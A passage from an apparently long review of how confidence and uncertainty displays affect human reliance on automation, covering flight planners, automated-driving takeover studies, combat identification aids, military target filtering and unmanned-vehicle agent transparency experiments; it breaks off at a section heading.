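When pilots weren't shown a probability, they treated low-risk and high-risk aircraft almost identically, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the difference in risk themselves. When they were shown one, they spent less effort on the low-risk aircraft and kept searching for alternatives for the high-risk ones. The extra alarm level produced the same kind of selective checking in the simulated chemical plant.

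The reasons in the Logic condition made almost no further difference to what pilots checked, although trust was highest in that condition and lowest in Baseline. Pilots accepted between 73% and 95% of recommendations, depending on the condition and the risk. The paper's summary says that agreement rose with transparency, but its statistical test found no significant effect.

The reduction in checking would be welcome only if pilots still caught bad recommendations. The experiment couldn't test this because every recommendation was the best option available by the planner's own calculations, so pilots lost nothing when they stopped checking. On a real flight, a pilot reassured by a high probability would be less likely to open the weather report that revealed a mistake.

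The searches for high-risk aircraft show a different problem, which is that the display gave the plan's chance of success but not the planner's confidence that it had found the best airport. Sadler and colleagues observe that pilots seemed to accept the planner's risk estimate but not that it had found the best alternative. Pilots could request the same figures for other airports, but only one at a time. Listing the next-best airports and their probabilities beside the recommendation would let pilots compare them directly and save much of the searching.

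### Whether later work confirms the icing result

No one appears to have published a direct replication of McGuirl and Sarter's experiment. Parmar's results also support giving people probabilities, but they don't isolate the effect of confidence information. The NASA study shows that a probability changes what pilots check, but not that it helps them reject wrong advice. Some later experiments with planners for unmanned vehicles found no benefit from stated confidence.

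*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) is a case study of how trust develops between pilots and an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. Flight tests expose pilots to real risk, which a simulator can't. But a case study can't show the effect of a confidence display, because that requires comparing similar pilots with and without one.

Price tested confidence displays outside aviation, with people choosing among prescription drug insurance plans. A decision aid recommended a plan, and participants could agree, disagree or look at more information first. Some saw the aid's confidence as a number, a bar, a pie chart, a color, a word or a facial expression, while a control group saw no confidence information. None of the displays improved trust calibration or decisions compared with the control.

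This is consistent with the icing result because the tasks differ in ways that could affect the outcome. An instructor pilot knows a lot about flying and soon feels whether a response is working, whereas someone comparing insurance plans may lack both the expertise and that feedback. Price concludes that the type of decision may determine whether confidence information is worth showing, and recommends testing any display that includes it against a version that doesn't before deploying it.

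## Experiments in automated driving

At level 3 of SAE International's scale of driving automation, drivers don't have to watch the road while the system is on. They may watch a video, for example, but they have to take over when the car alerts them. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) call this a safety conundrum in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, because drivers who are doing something else know less about the traffic around them when they have to take over. They need to notice in time that they might have to, while mostly attending to something else.

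A takeover request, given as a tone or message, requires the driver to start driving within seconds. A confidence display leaves the car in control and gives the driver a chance to look up and understand the situation before any request comes. Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2016) tested such a notice in *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*. It meant only that the driver should be especially vigilant. They describe choosing the confidence level that triggers the notice as essentially a policy decision that weighs the benefits and drawbacks of keeping the automation on.

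Researchers measure how soon drivers take over and how well. Time to takeover is the time from the takeover request to the driver's first use of the wheel or pedals. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit an obstacle if nothing changed, so a longer time means a larger safety margin. A driver who grabs the wheel within a second and swerves into the next lane reacts quickly but takes over badly. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulator study without a confidence display, therefore assesses reaction time separately from takeover quality.

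### Displays in the instrument panel

*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested a symbol of an uncertain-looking face that appeared in unclear situations. Two groups of drivers, one with the symbol and one without, used both a more reliable and a less reliable system while doing other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision. They also seemed more aware of the situation and better understood that the system could fail, yet they trusted it more.

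Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) used seven bars to show drivers how well the car could cope with current conditions. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, reports that drivers with the bars could look away from the road and do other tasks for longer than drivers without them, but took over control faster. According to Gerber and colleagues, drivers with the bars also trusted the automation less, which Helldin and colleagues interpreted as better-calibrated trust.

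The face and the bars had opposite effects on reported trust, but both helped drivers take over. The bars also let drivers look away from the road for longer, which is safe only if the bars drop before the car gets into trouble. Otherwise, a driver who relies on them may be looking elsewhere when the car fails.

*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) examined more of the steps between seeing the display and taking over. In a simulator, 34 people rode at 70 mph along a British motorway for 20 minutes while doing a visual search task on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility from about 1 km to as little as 91 metres. For one group, the instrument panel showed a heartbeat that rose from 50 beats per minute in clear conditions to 140 in the thickest fog, and the screen flashed red at each increase. The heartbeat depended only on visibility, so it showed input uncertainty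 rather than the car's estimated chance of driving safely.

The car issued only one request for help, 7 seconds (about 220 metres at 70 mph) before it would have hit a stopped vehicle. By then, the heartbeat had been at its maximum for 40 seconds.

| Average for each group | Heartbeat display | No display |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the request to the first input | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
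| Highest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

Drivers with the display kept a larger safety margin and steered less abruptly. Both differences were statistically significant, while the difference in reaction time was small and not significant. Drivers with the display probably had a better idea of where the other vehicles were. When the researchers froze the simulation earlier in the drive and asked about the traffic, this group gave more correct answers.

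Both groups could see the fog, but only drivers with the display trusted the car less as the fog thickened, while the others' trust ratings stayed similar. Drivers with the display also spent more of their time looking at the road. The share was 22 percentage points higher in the 40 seconds before the request than in the previous 40 seconds, when the air was clear. Drivers without the display did not significantly change how they divided their attention.

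Despite these benefits, drivers with the display reported more effort, and particularly disliked having to keep checking it. It took up 12% of their viewing time before the request. They also completed fewer search tasks than the other group even in clear conditions, when they had little reason to hold back. Gerber and colleagues suggest that people might turn off a display that gets in the way like this.

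The experiment also tested the display only when it was right. The car failed only once, when the heartbeat was at its highest, so drivers who followed the display were already watching the road. A failure in clear weather, with the heartbeat at 50, would test whether the display can also make drivers less careful.

### Cues outside the instrument panel

Kunze next looked for a way to show uncertainty without making drivers check a screen. The new design had a strip of lights above the tablet and vibrating motors in the seat. It was off when uncertainty was very low and became more insistent at each of three higher levels. Twenty-four people tried both this design and the heartbeat display in the simulator.

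When uncertainty rose, people took an average of 2.6 seconds to look at the road with the lights and vibration, compared with 7.8 seconds with the heartbeat. At 70 mph, a car travels about 160 metres in those extra 5.2 seconds. The delay with the heartbeat varied widely (standard deviation 8.2 seconds), so some people probably noticed the change almost at once and others much later. At the highest uncertainty level, people watched the road 45% of the time with the lights and vibration and 32% with the heartbeat. At the lowest level, they completed search tasks at about the same rate with both designs.

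The same 24 people also took over better and reported less workload with the lights and vibration, and the benefits for trust calibration remained. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the new design was in a different position from the heartbeat, added vibration and replaced numbers with simpler signals. The experiment also didn't include a condition with no display.

A cue near the driver's line of sight may not be enough when the other activity is entertaining. Gerber and colleagues had 215 people sit in a simulator that played a 14-minute recorded drive while they watched short documentaries on a simulated head-up display, which overlays images on the view ahead. One group also saw bars beside the video that grew and changed from green to red as uncertainty increased. For another group, a "check environment" message replaced the picture when uncertainty was high,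 while the sound continued. A third group had both. The uncertainty level came from 18 experts who had rated the recording moment by moment.

| What participants had | Average time looking at the video | Share of the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s | 56% |
| Video with bars | 512 s | 61% |
| Video with interruptions | 376 s | 45% |
| Video with both | 355 s | 42% |

The bars alone did not significantly change how long people looked at the video, but interruptions significantly reduced it. Some of that reduction was inevitable because the picture was missing during interruptions. But people in both interruption groups also looked at the video less while it was playing, so they kept checking the road after the picture came back. Total viewing time did not differ significantly between these two groups, although the gaze recordings suggested that people who also had the bars monitored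 the road better.

An interruption falls between a confidence display and a takeover request, since it requires the driver to pay attention but not to take control of the car. People couldn't ignore it, which may be why it worked and the bars didn't. The experiment recorded where people looked, but not how well they took over. All participants also had to press a button whenever they saw a certain sign, which gave them an extra reason to watch the road.

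Most of these experiments gave people little time to get used to a display. Kunze describes an exception, a 2019 study by Large, Burnett and colleagues. Participants made simulated 30-minute commutes on five consecutive days and could do whatever they liked on the way. One group had a screen in the center console that showed the status of each of the car's sensors in green, amber or red. In an emergency on the fourth day, this group was ready to drive sooner, meaning that they had looked at the road and put at least one hand on the wheel.

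A display like this can also show which part of the system is uncertain. Kunze tested uncertainty information for separate driving functions and concluded that designers have to consider the extra workload.

### Unnecessary warnings and slower decisions

The heartbeat experiment had one failure, and the display gave good warning of it. Tijerina and colleagues examined what happens when many warnings are false alarms. In a moving simulator, 34 people rode along a highway for 32 minutes, with 16 stretches where the car might drift out of its lane. Every reduced-confidence notice came before a real drift for some participants, while others received many notices that no drift followed. The researchers also varied whether drivers could see why the car drifted and whether it drifted towards busy traffic or a wide shoulder.

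Drivers were least likely to take over before a drift began when they often received unnecessary notices and could not see the cause. Some also responded later. Delayed responses were less common when every notice came before a real drift. This resembles the cry-wolf effect of alarms that go off too easily. Drivers still rated the notices useful and acceptable in all conditions. With eight combinations of conditions, each group had only about four people, so the differences need confirmation in a larger study.

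Confidence information can also come too late to help. In *Can you rely on me?*, Peintner, Manger and Riener (2022) tested a car that could not predict with certainty what a pedestrian would do. The car showed whether it would stop or drive through, and the 49 participants could enter their own decision instead. They took longer to enter one when the car also showed a confidence value, and longest when that value was low. With a confidence value, they also trusted the car less and found the interface less usable than without one.

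A low confidence value gives drivers a good reason to look at the pedestrian themselves, so a slower decision may be better. But at 50 km per hour, a car travels 14 metres every second. Drivers with the heartbeat display had 40 seconds to prepare, whereas drivers here had the confidence value as one more thing to consider while deciding.

### Confidence percentages for pedestrians

*Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers useful evidence on how people without training react to a confidence percentage, although it studied pedestrians, who can't take control of the car as an operator could. In virtual reality, 26 people, mostly students and young professionals, crossed a street at night in front of a driverless car. The car always projected a green zebra crossing onto the road and always stopped, but participants did not know beforehand that it would stop.

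In two of the four conditions, a screen on the front of the car showed "Pedestrian Detected" with either 90% or 20%. In the other two, the car signaled doubt by slowing down, speeding up again and then stopping, more abruptly when its confidence was supposed to be low.

Participants trusted the car more and felt safer when it signaled high confidence. They also preferred the percentages to the uneven movement. This preference is only weak evidence that percentages are useful, because the cars that showed them also braked smoothly and no condition had smooth braking without a percentage.

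In interviews, 12 participants said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, and one took this as a sign of honesty. Eight said they would trust it less, some because they doubted that a driverless car should make mistakes at all. One participant would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, but another felt insecure even at 95%.

Participants trusted the car more at 90%, but it stopped just as reliably at 20%, so the higher trust is not evidence of better calibration. A real car might be only 20% sure that someone wants to cross and stop anyway as a precaution. Nothing on the screen indicated whether the number referred to detecting the person, predicting what they would do or deciding to stop. Seven participants understood it as confidence or certainty, six as accuracy in detecting the pedestrian, and four as the car's battery level.

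Drivers also need a clear label, because they could misread an unexplained number on a dashboard in the same way. They also differ in whether they find an admission of uncertainty reassuring or alarming. The size of the effect on trust may be different for drivers, because they can get training, watch the car for longer and take control.

### Recent driver studies and production cars

No on-road experiment with a confidence display for drivers appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The evidence therefore comes from simulators, where participants face no physical danger and failures are far more common than on real roads. Kunze and colleagues acknowledge that even one failure in 20 minutes is unrealistically frequent. A driver who gets a takeover request once in several months may stop noticing a cue that worked well in a half-hour experiment.

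*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), a study of displays that show what an automated car is doing, cites an experiment in which showing the car's planned path increased trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental workload. Showing more predictions therefore does not always make a display easier to use, even when they concern traffic that might cause a problem.

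*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) considers cars that both drive and talk to the people inside. It warns that a plausible explanation can change people's confidence without making the car more capable, and that trust earned by good advice might affect how much they rely on its driving. It also cites research in which passengers rated a car favorably but tried to get around its refusal to speed.

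There is no clear evidence that any production car shows its driver a graded confidence signal. The closest examples may be the screens that Luo and colleagues describe in Waymo's driverless taxis and in cars with Tesla's Full Self-Driving. These screens show an object as a dog, a cat or a deer if the software has recognized it, and as an ambiguous white dot if it hasn't. The dot indicates uncertainty about one object, but not how likely the car is to need help.

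In 2019, Kunze noted that cars on sale relied on user manuals to explain what their automation could do, and cited research that found this insufficient. A manual can list fog as a limitation, but the driver still has to judge whether the fog ahead is thick enough to affect the automation.

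## Target identification in experiments and military use

Combat identification means working out whether a person or vehicle is friendly, hostile or neutral. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of three years of Canadian defence research, describes one kind of aid for foot soldiers that can confirm friends but not enemies. An interrogator on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query to the target. If the target is a friendly soldier, a transponder on their helmet decodes the query and replies.

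No reply means only "unknown". The person could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken.

### How likely an "unknown" is to be hostile

Suppose 90% of friendly soldiers reply when interrogated, and enemies and civilians never do. In a place with h hostile people, f friendly soldiers and c civilians, Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone who doesn't reply is hostile:

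P(hostile | no reply) = h / (h + c + 0.1f)

The table applies this to three invented groups of 100 people.

| Local mix | People who don't reply | Chance that an "unknown" is hostile | The same chance if every friend replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hostile, 50 friendly | 55 | 91% | 100% |
| 10 hostile, 90 friendly | 19 | 53% | 100% |
| 10 hostile, 40 friendly, 50 civilians | 64 | 16% | 17% |

The percentage for "unknown" varies between rows even though the device is the same, so no single value can be right everywhere. A figure measured in an exercise without civilians would be badly wrong in a town. Better transponders would hardly help in a town, because most of the people who don't reply there are civilians.

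To interpret "unknown", a soldier therefore needs to know who is likely to be in the area. Bryant reports that knowledge of the enemy, the terrain and the local culture greatly helps soldiers make correct identifications, but that the technology proposed to support identification does not help them acquire this knowledge.

A briefing can also change what soldiers expect. In one of the project's experiments, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each person they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. When the briefing mentioned a general threat, they reported more hostile contacts. They did not become significantly better at recognizing real enemies. They also misidentified slightly more friends and neutrals as hostile, but that increase was only marginally significant.

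The appearance of friends and enemies can also be ambiguous. In another experiment, participants tended to shoot more friends when some friends had a conspicuous feature that normally marked an enemy. When enemies' appearance was uncertain, participants shot fewer enemies but no more friends. Ambiguity about friends therefore poses the greater risk of friendly fire.

### Measuring reliance on the aid

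The Canadian project used signal detection theory to measure reliance on this aid. Counting how often soldiers shoot at "unknown" targets isn't enough, because the right rate depends on the local mix of enemies and friends. In the project's analysis, a hit means shooting an enemy and a false alarm means shooting a friend. The researchers calculated the best response bias for each condition from the share of enemies and the payoffs for each outcome, then compared it with participants' actual bias. If a participant's bias toward shooting at "unknown" targets was stronger than the best bias, the participant was relying on the aid too much.

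The best cut-off after an aid's answer depends heavily on the mix. Suppose a soldier can tell enemies from friends by eye with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, and both kinds of error are equally bad. For an "unknown", the formula gives a best cut-off of −1.15 in the table's first mix, which strongly favours shooting, and −0.05 in the second, which is close to neutral. A soldier who kept the first cut-off in the second mix would shoot about five of the nine friends who failed to reply. With the better cut-off, the soldier would shoot one or two of them and still shoot eight or nine of the ten enemies.

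The best cut-off also changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as failing to shoot an enemy, the best cut-off in the first mix rises from −1.15 to zero, which is neutral.

### Telling soldiers how reliable "unknown" is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether telling people the reliability of a simulated target identification aid would help them rely on it more appropriately. According to Bryant, participants found the reliability hard to estimate. Those who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. But belief and reliance were not closely correlated, which suggests that belief affected reliance through trust. When the researchers told participants the aid's true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate.

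This supports telling soldiers the reliability instead of expecting them to learn it from experience. But to know the reliability in the field, a commander would have to estimate the share of enemies, which an experimenter sets. A confident but wrong estimate could shift every soldier's cut-off in the wrong direction.

A second experiment examined differences between simulated aids and real prototypes, including how the soldier activated the aid and what form its feedback took. These differences changed how much participants trusted the aid but generally not how much they relied on it.

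Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then compared ways to display the reliability. One design was a graphic that dimmed and degraded as reliability fell, like the degraded icons for doubtful radar contacts. The other showed reliability as a continuous proportion. The researchers also varied whether the reliability was part of the identification signal or separate from it. Bryant reports that the degraded graphic increased sensitivity, and that combining identification and reliability information led to more appropriate reliance than separating them.

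The better reliance makes sense, because a soldier who sees a combined signal can't read the identification without also seeing its reliability. The higher sensitivity is harder to explain, because the reliability of "unknown" contains no information about the particular person in the soldier's sights. It should move the cut-off without making that person easier to identify. Perhaps the graphic took less effort to read and left more attention for the target. Bryant's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so we can't tell from it how many shooting errors a better display would prevent.

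#### When a detection aid also suggests an identity

An aid designed only to find people can still influence identification. Suppose an automatic target detection system draws a box around 90% of enemies but only 60% of friends. If there are equal numbers of each, a person with a box is 60% likely to be an enemy, and a person without one is 80% likely to be a friend.

Justin Hollands, one of the Canadian researchers, described this effect in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*. Participants who knew which way the system was biased were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. They also detected targets much better with the system than without it, whichever way it was biased.

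In a virtual-reality experiment with such a system, 28 soldiers moved their cut-offs in response to its bias, but not far enough. People who judged colored dots with a decision aid also adjusted too little. Telling soldiers about a bias could help them adjust more fully, but the information has to be current, because a software update or a new sensor could reverse the bias.

### Separating ignorance from conflict

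A ship's or aircraft's command system combines evidence from several sensors. If it shows a 50% chance that a contact is military, there may be no evidence either way, or strong evidence both for and against. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) proposes a method that distinguishes these cases. Farrell developed it at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the US military.

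Ordinary probability divides 100% among the individual possibilities. A belief function can also assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. If the only possibilities are military and civil, belief in "military or civil" measures ignorance. Belief in the empty set, which contains neither possibility, measures conflict.

The method combines two pieces of evidence in one of two ways:

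- If both are reliable and concern the same contact, the software multiplies their beliefs and assigns each product to what the two have in common. "Military" and "civil" have nothing in common, so their product counts as conflict.
- If only one of them applies to the contact and nobody knows which, the software assigns each product to everything that either piece of evidence allows. "Military" and "civil" then become "military or civil", which adds to ignorance.

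To support a decision, the software converts the result back to a probability. It splits ignorance equally between the options and leaves out conflict:

P(military) = (belief in military + ½ × ignorance) / (1 − conflict)

The table shows three situations that all produce a probability of 50%. In the second and third, one piece of evidence gives 90% military and 10% civil, and the other gives the reverse.

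| Situation | Military | Civil | Ignorance | Conflict | P(military) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Two sensors disagree about one aircraft | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.82 | 50% |
| Two aircraft cross and the system loses track of which is which | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0 | 50% |

The operator should respond differently in each case. If there is no evidence, any sensor that can detect the contact would help. If two sensors disagree, the operator should check whether one is faulty or they are observing different aircraft. If two aircraft have crossed, identifying either one would also identify the other.

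In Farrell's analysis of the crossing example, keeping the old labels would give each aircraft a 50% chance of having the wrong one, while marking both "unknown" would discard what the system knew. The proposed software instead reports a broader category that still fits both, such as "aircraft". If a sensor then gives one of them a 90% chance of being civil, combining this with the earlier evidence brings the probability for that aircraft back to 90%, with a conflict of 0.09.

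Conflict can also mean that the true answer isn't among the options considered. Farrell illustrates this with a well-known puzzle in which one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of migraine and a 1% chance of a stroke, while another gives a 99% chance of allergies and a 1% chance of a stroke. Standard methods give a stroke a probability of 100%, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. The belief function assigns 0.01% to a stroke and 99.99% to conflict, which Farrell interprets as a diagnosis neither doctor considered.

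This example exaggerates the weakness of ordinary probability. The absurd result arises because each doctor gives the other's main diagnosis no chance. If each gave it 0.1% and reduced the chance of a stroke to 0.9%, the standard calculation would give about 4% for stroke and 48% each for migraine and allergies. The high conflict could also mean that one doctor is wrong. But these percentages would not show that the doctors disagreed, so a separate conflict warning would still be useful.

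Operators may not have time to interpret four belief figures for each contact. Farrell warns against giving a busy operator every plausible identity with its own figure, and recommends the most concise answer that doesn't lose too much detail. An interface could follow this advice by showing one identity, with a short note such as "sensors disagree" or "tracks crossed at 14:05" when the operator needs to know why the identity is uncertain.

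### Filtering detections by confidence

A system can also use confidence scores to decide which detections an operator sees. Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence* describes how the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Task Force prepared to test this in the Army's 2021 exercises. The software would combine data from many sensors, send other sensors to check a possible target, and calculate its confidence that the target was real. Humans would see only a selection of the results.

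Agreement between sensors can raise confidence quickly. Suppose a target is equally likely to be a real tank or a decoy, and the radar, infrared and camera readings are each three times as likely from a real tank as from a decoy. If the sensors' errors are independent, the three readings together make the odds of a real tank 27 to 1, or about 96%. A decoy built to fool all three sensors would break that assumption, and the true probability could be much lower than 96%.

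Doug Matty, the task force's director, told Breaking Defense that filtering had sped up an earlier mission. The system did not flood the operator with false detections or send all its video, so keeping a person involved added little time. Matty did not give a threshold, error rates or a count of real targets that the filter removed.

Operators can't check a detection they never see. Suppose sensors report 200 possible vehicles, of which 20 are real, and a filter passes 30 reports, including 15 real vehicles. The filter raises the accuracy of the operator's list from 10% to 50% but hides five real vehicles. An operator who judged the system only by the list's accuracy would not notice the loss. The interface could reduce this problem by showing the filter's threshold and the number of hidden detections, and by letting the operator lower the threshold for a particular area.

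The task force also planned to show humans some unlikely reports that would be important if true, such as a possible enemy commando team near headquarters. It proposed measuring a report's surprise in bits, as −log₂(p), where p is the probability of the event. An event with a 50% chance scores 1 bit, and one with a chance of 1 in 1,000 scores about 10.

Surprising reports are often false alarms. Suppose commandos are present on 1 in 1,000 occasions, and the sensors always detect them but also raise a false alarm on 1% of the other occasions. Then only about 9% of the reports of commandos are real. A 9% chance may still justify a warning, but operators who are used to seeing only high-confidence detections could assume that the warning is equally reliable. The interface should therefore show whether it selected a report for its confidence or its importance.

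### Scores and thresholds in targeting systems

Militaries publish little about the confidence scores in the targeting systems they use. The US military's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and prioritize targets. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) says that Palantir built the system, that it runs Anthropic's language model Claude, and that it helped generate and prioritize targets in the war between the United States and Iran.

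The public figures for Maven cover its accuracy but not its thresholds. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's figure could fall below 30% in snow. Although these figures describe an earlier version of the system, they show why an operator would need a confidence score that drops when snow reduces accuracy, unlike that of the Air Force program, which kept reporting 90% confidence while it was right about 25% of the time.

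The most detailed public account of a score threshold in a targeting system is disputed. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The officers said the number of people marked as targets depended on the rating the military chose as its cut-off. They also said that a check of several hundred cases had found the system about 90% accurate, and that staff often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike.

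The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, the 90% figure would have been a poor guide to individual cases, because people just above the cut-off would probably have been misidentified more often than people with the highest ratings. Lowering the cut-off would add more of these doubtful cases, so the accuracy measured at the higher cut-off would no longer apply.

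### What the rules require of interfaces

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled military decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether approval is meaningful depends partly on what the interface shows the person giving it.

The main US policy on autonomy in weapon systems is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions.

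These requirements don't explicitly call for a confidence display. An interface could report that every sensor is working without indicating how likely an identification is to be right. Bryant goes further and recommends that identification aids include information about how reliable their outputs are, so that users can adjust their trust.

The directive also applies to weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets may fall outside it. This could happen when an analyst approves a recommendation and a crew then attacks with a conventional weapon, even though the software's score influenced the attack.

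Some civilian rules are more specific. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. However, the act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

The law of armed conflict sets no percentage threshold for doubt about a person's identity. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, armed forces must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one, so a missing transponder reply can't justify an attack by itself. An interface that used the same red symbol for "unknown" and "hostile" would make that rule harder to follow.

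## Experiments with planners for unmanned vehicles

Several research teams have used versions of the Recommender's task, in which the operator chooses between Plan A and Plan B, both proposed by a planning agent that is sometimes wrong. The plans use a mix of unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats.

The main American experiments added statements about uncertain inputs to the display, such as a warning that fog might slow a vehicle. An Australian experiment instead stated the agent's confidence in its final recommendation. The American results seem to favor showing uncertainty and the Australian result does not, but the experiments also differ in other ways.

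### Naming what the agent is unsure of

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. The agent recommended the wrong plan in three of every eight missions. In those missions it calculated correctly but lacked outside information that participants had received as messages, such as a change in what the commander wanted or a new intelligence report.

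*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes the three displays. The first showed only the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasoning, as text and as a wheel whose wedges showed how much weight the agent gave to factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The third added uncertainty by making a wedge and a vehicle icon transparent and by listing in text what was uncertain, such as the effect of fog on speed.

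The table shows the average acceptance and rejection rates from Bhaskara's review. The values in the last two columns come from applying the usual formulas to those averages, so they are approximate.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct choices | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 68% | 0.8 |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% | 1.6 |
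| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 2.1 |

With the third display, participants rejected significantly more wrong advice than with the second, and they accepted correct advice about as often. This suggests that they judged the advice better and did not just become more suspicious of it. They did not take longer to decide or report a higher workload.

However, each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so a rise from 67% to 81% means the average participant caught 2.4 of them instead of 2.0. The third display also belonged to level 3 of the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which combines uncertainty with the agent's projections of what will happen. The improvement may therefore not be due to uncertainty alone.

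It is also unclear why a warning about fog would help someone notice that the commander's wishes had changed. Perhaps seeing any stated uncertainty made participants compare the plan with their messages more carefully. A confidence percentage for the whole plan might have been less useful here, because an agent that hasn't received the commander's latest message can't lower its confidence in response.

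### The IMPACT experiment

The journal article *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) describes the next experiment, which tried to separate uncertainty from projections. The experiment was part of IMPACT, a US Defense Department project on software that helps one person manage many unmanned vehicles. Fifty-three students defended a simulated base with two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats. They again completed three blocks of eight missions, and the agent was right in five of every eight.

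All three displays included the agent's reasoning. The second added projections, such as which vehicle would arrive first, and the third added uncertainty to those projections. According to Bhaskara, each uncertainty statement described what the agent did not know and what it had assumed instead. In one example, the agent did not know how long a search would take and assumed that the vehicles would find the man quickly. An operator with reason to think the man is hiding can reject that assumption, and perhaps the plan too.

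Participants accepted the most correct advice and rejected the most incorrect advice with the third display. But the significant differences were between the third display and the first, which showed neither projections nor uncertainty. Comparing the second display with the third would isolate the effect of uncertainty, but no significant difference between them was reported. The improvement might have come mostly from the projections, mostly from the uncertainty, or from the combination of both.

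Participants were slowest with the third display, although they did not report a significantly higher workload. Stowers and colleagues attribute the delay to reading the extra information and consider it small, but it might matter to an operator who has only seconds to respond.

### Lower usability, and papers that may share data

Participants in the IMPACT experiment found the agent most usable with projections and least usable once uncertainty was added. They trusted the agent's analysis of information most when the display included uncertainty, but trusted its suggestions most when the display showed projections without uncertainty. Participants may have seen the statements of uncertainty as evidence of careful analysis and also as reasons to doubt the resulting advice. Somewhat lower trust in suggestions could be appropriate for an agent that is wrong in three missions out of eight.

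*Intelligent Agent Transparency*, an earlier conference paper by Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016), also reported that usability appeared to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, while performance improved. This is probably not an independent finding, because Bhaskara's account of the 2016 experiment has the same kind of agent, sequence of three displays and pattern of results as the IMPACT experiment. Bhaskara also points out that the 2016 paper did not report the statistics needed to judge whether its differences were significant.

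The later article describes the displays differently. Its summary says the first display shows only vehicle locations and routes, the second adds reasoning, and the third adds uncertainty, but it does not mention projections. The summary may simplify the design, or the displays may differ from those in the earlier paper. Under either description, finding the separate effect of showing uncertainty requires comparing the second and third displays. Reviewers counting studies should treat the two papers as one experiment unless the original data show otherwise.

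Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that operators' trust did not rise further when the interface added uncertainty. This paper may overlap with others, since two of its authors, Stowers and Selkowitz, had published similar experiments in 2016. In the experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, participants watched a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Solid blocks showed the robot's predicted use of resources, and half-transparent blocks showed how much more it might use.

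Participants trusted that robot more when they saw its projected outcomes than when they saw only its status or reasoning. When the display also showed uncertainty, trust no longer differed significantly from trust with any other display. Participants' understanding of the robot's reasoning and likely future followed a similar pattern. But they monitored the robot without accepting or rejecting plans, so the experiment did not test whether the half-transparent blocks would have improved a decision.

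Mercado and colleagues did not find these drawbacks. Participants trusted the agent's decisions more when it showed its reasoning and uncertainty than when it showed only the basic plan. Usability was about the same with and without uncertainty, as long as the reasoning was shown. The interfaces in the two experiments differed in layout and wording, so the lower usability in the IMPACT experiment may be due more to a crowded screen than to a dislike of seeing uncertainty.

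In another experiment from Bhaskara's review, Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy of manned and unmanned vehicles while an agent suggested route changes. Participants accepted wrong advice less often when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When the display also showed how old the fog report was, they accepted wrong advice more often again. The age of a report matters only if the operator knows how quickly fog clears, which the display did not show.

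### Confidence labels for the whole recommendation

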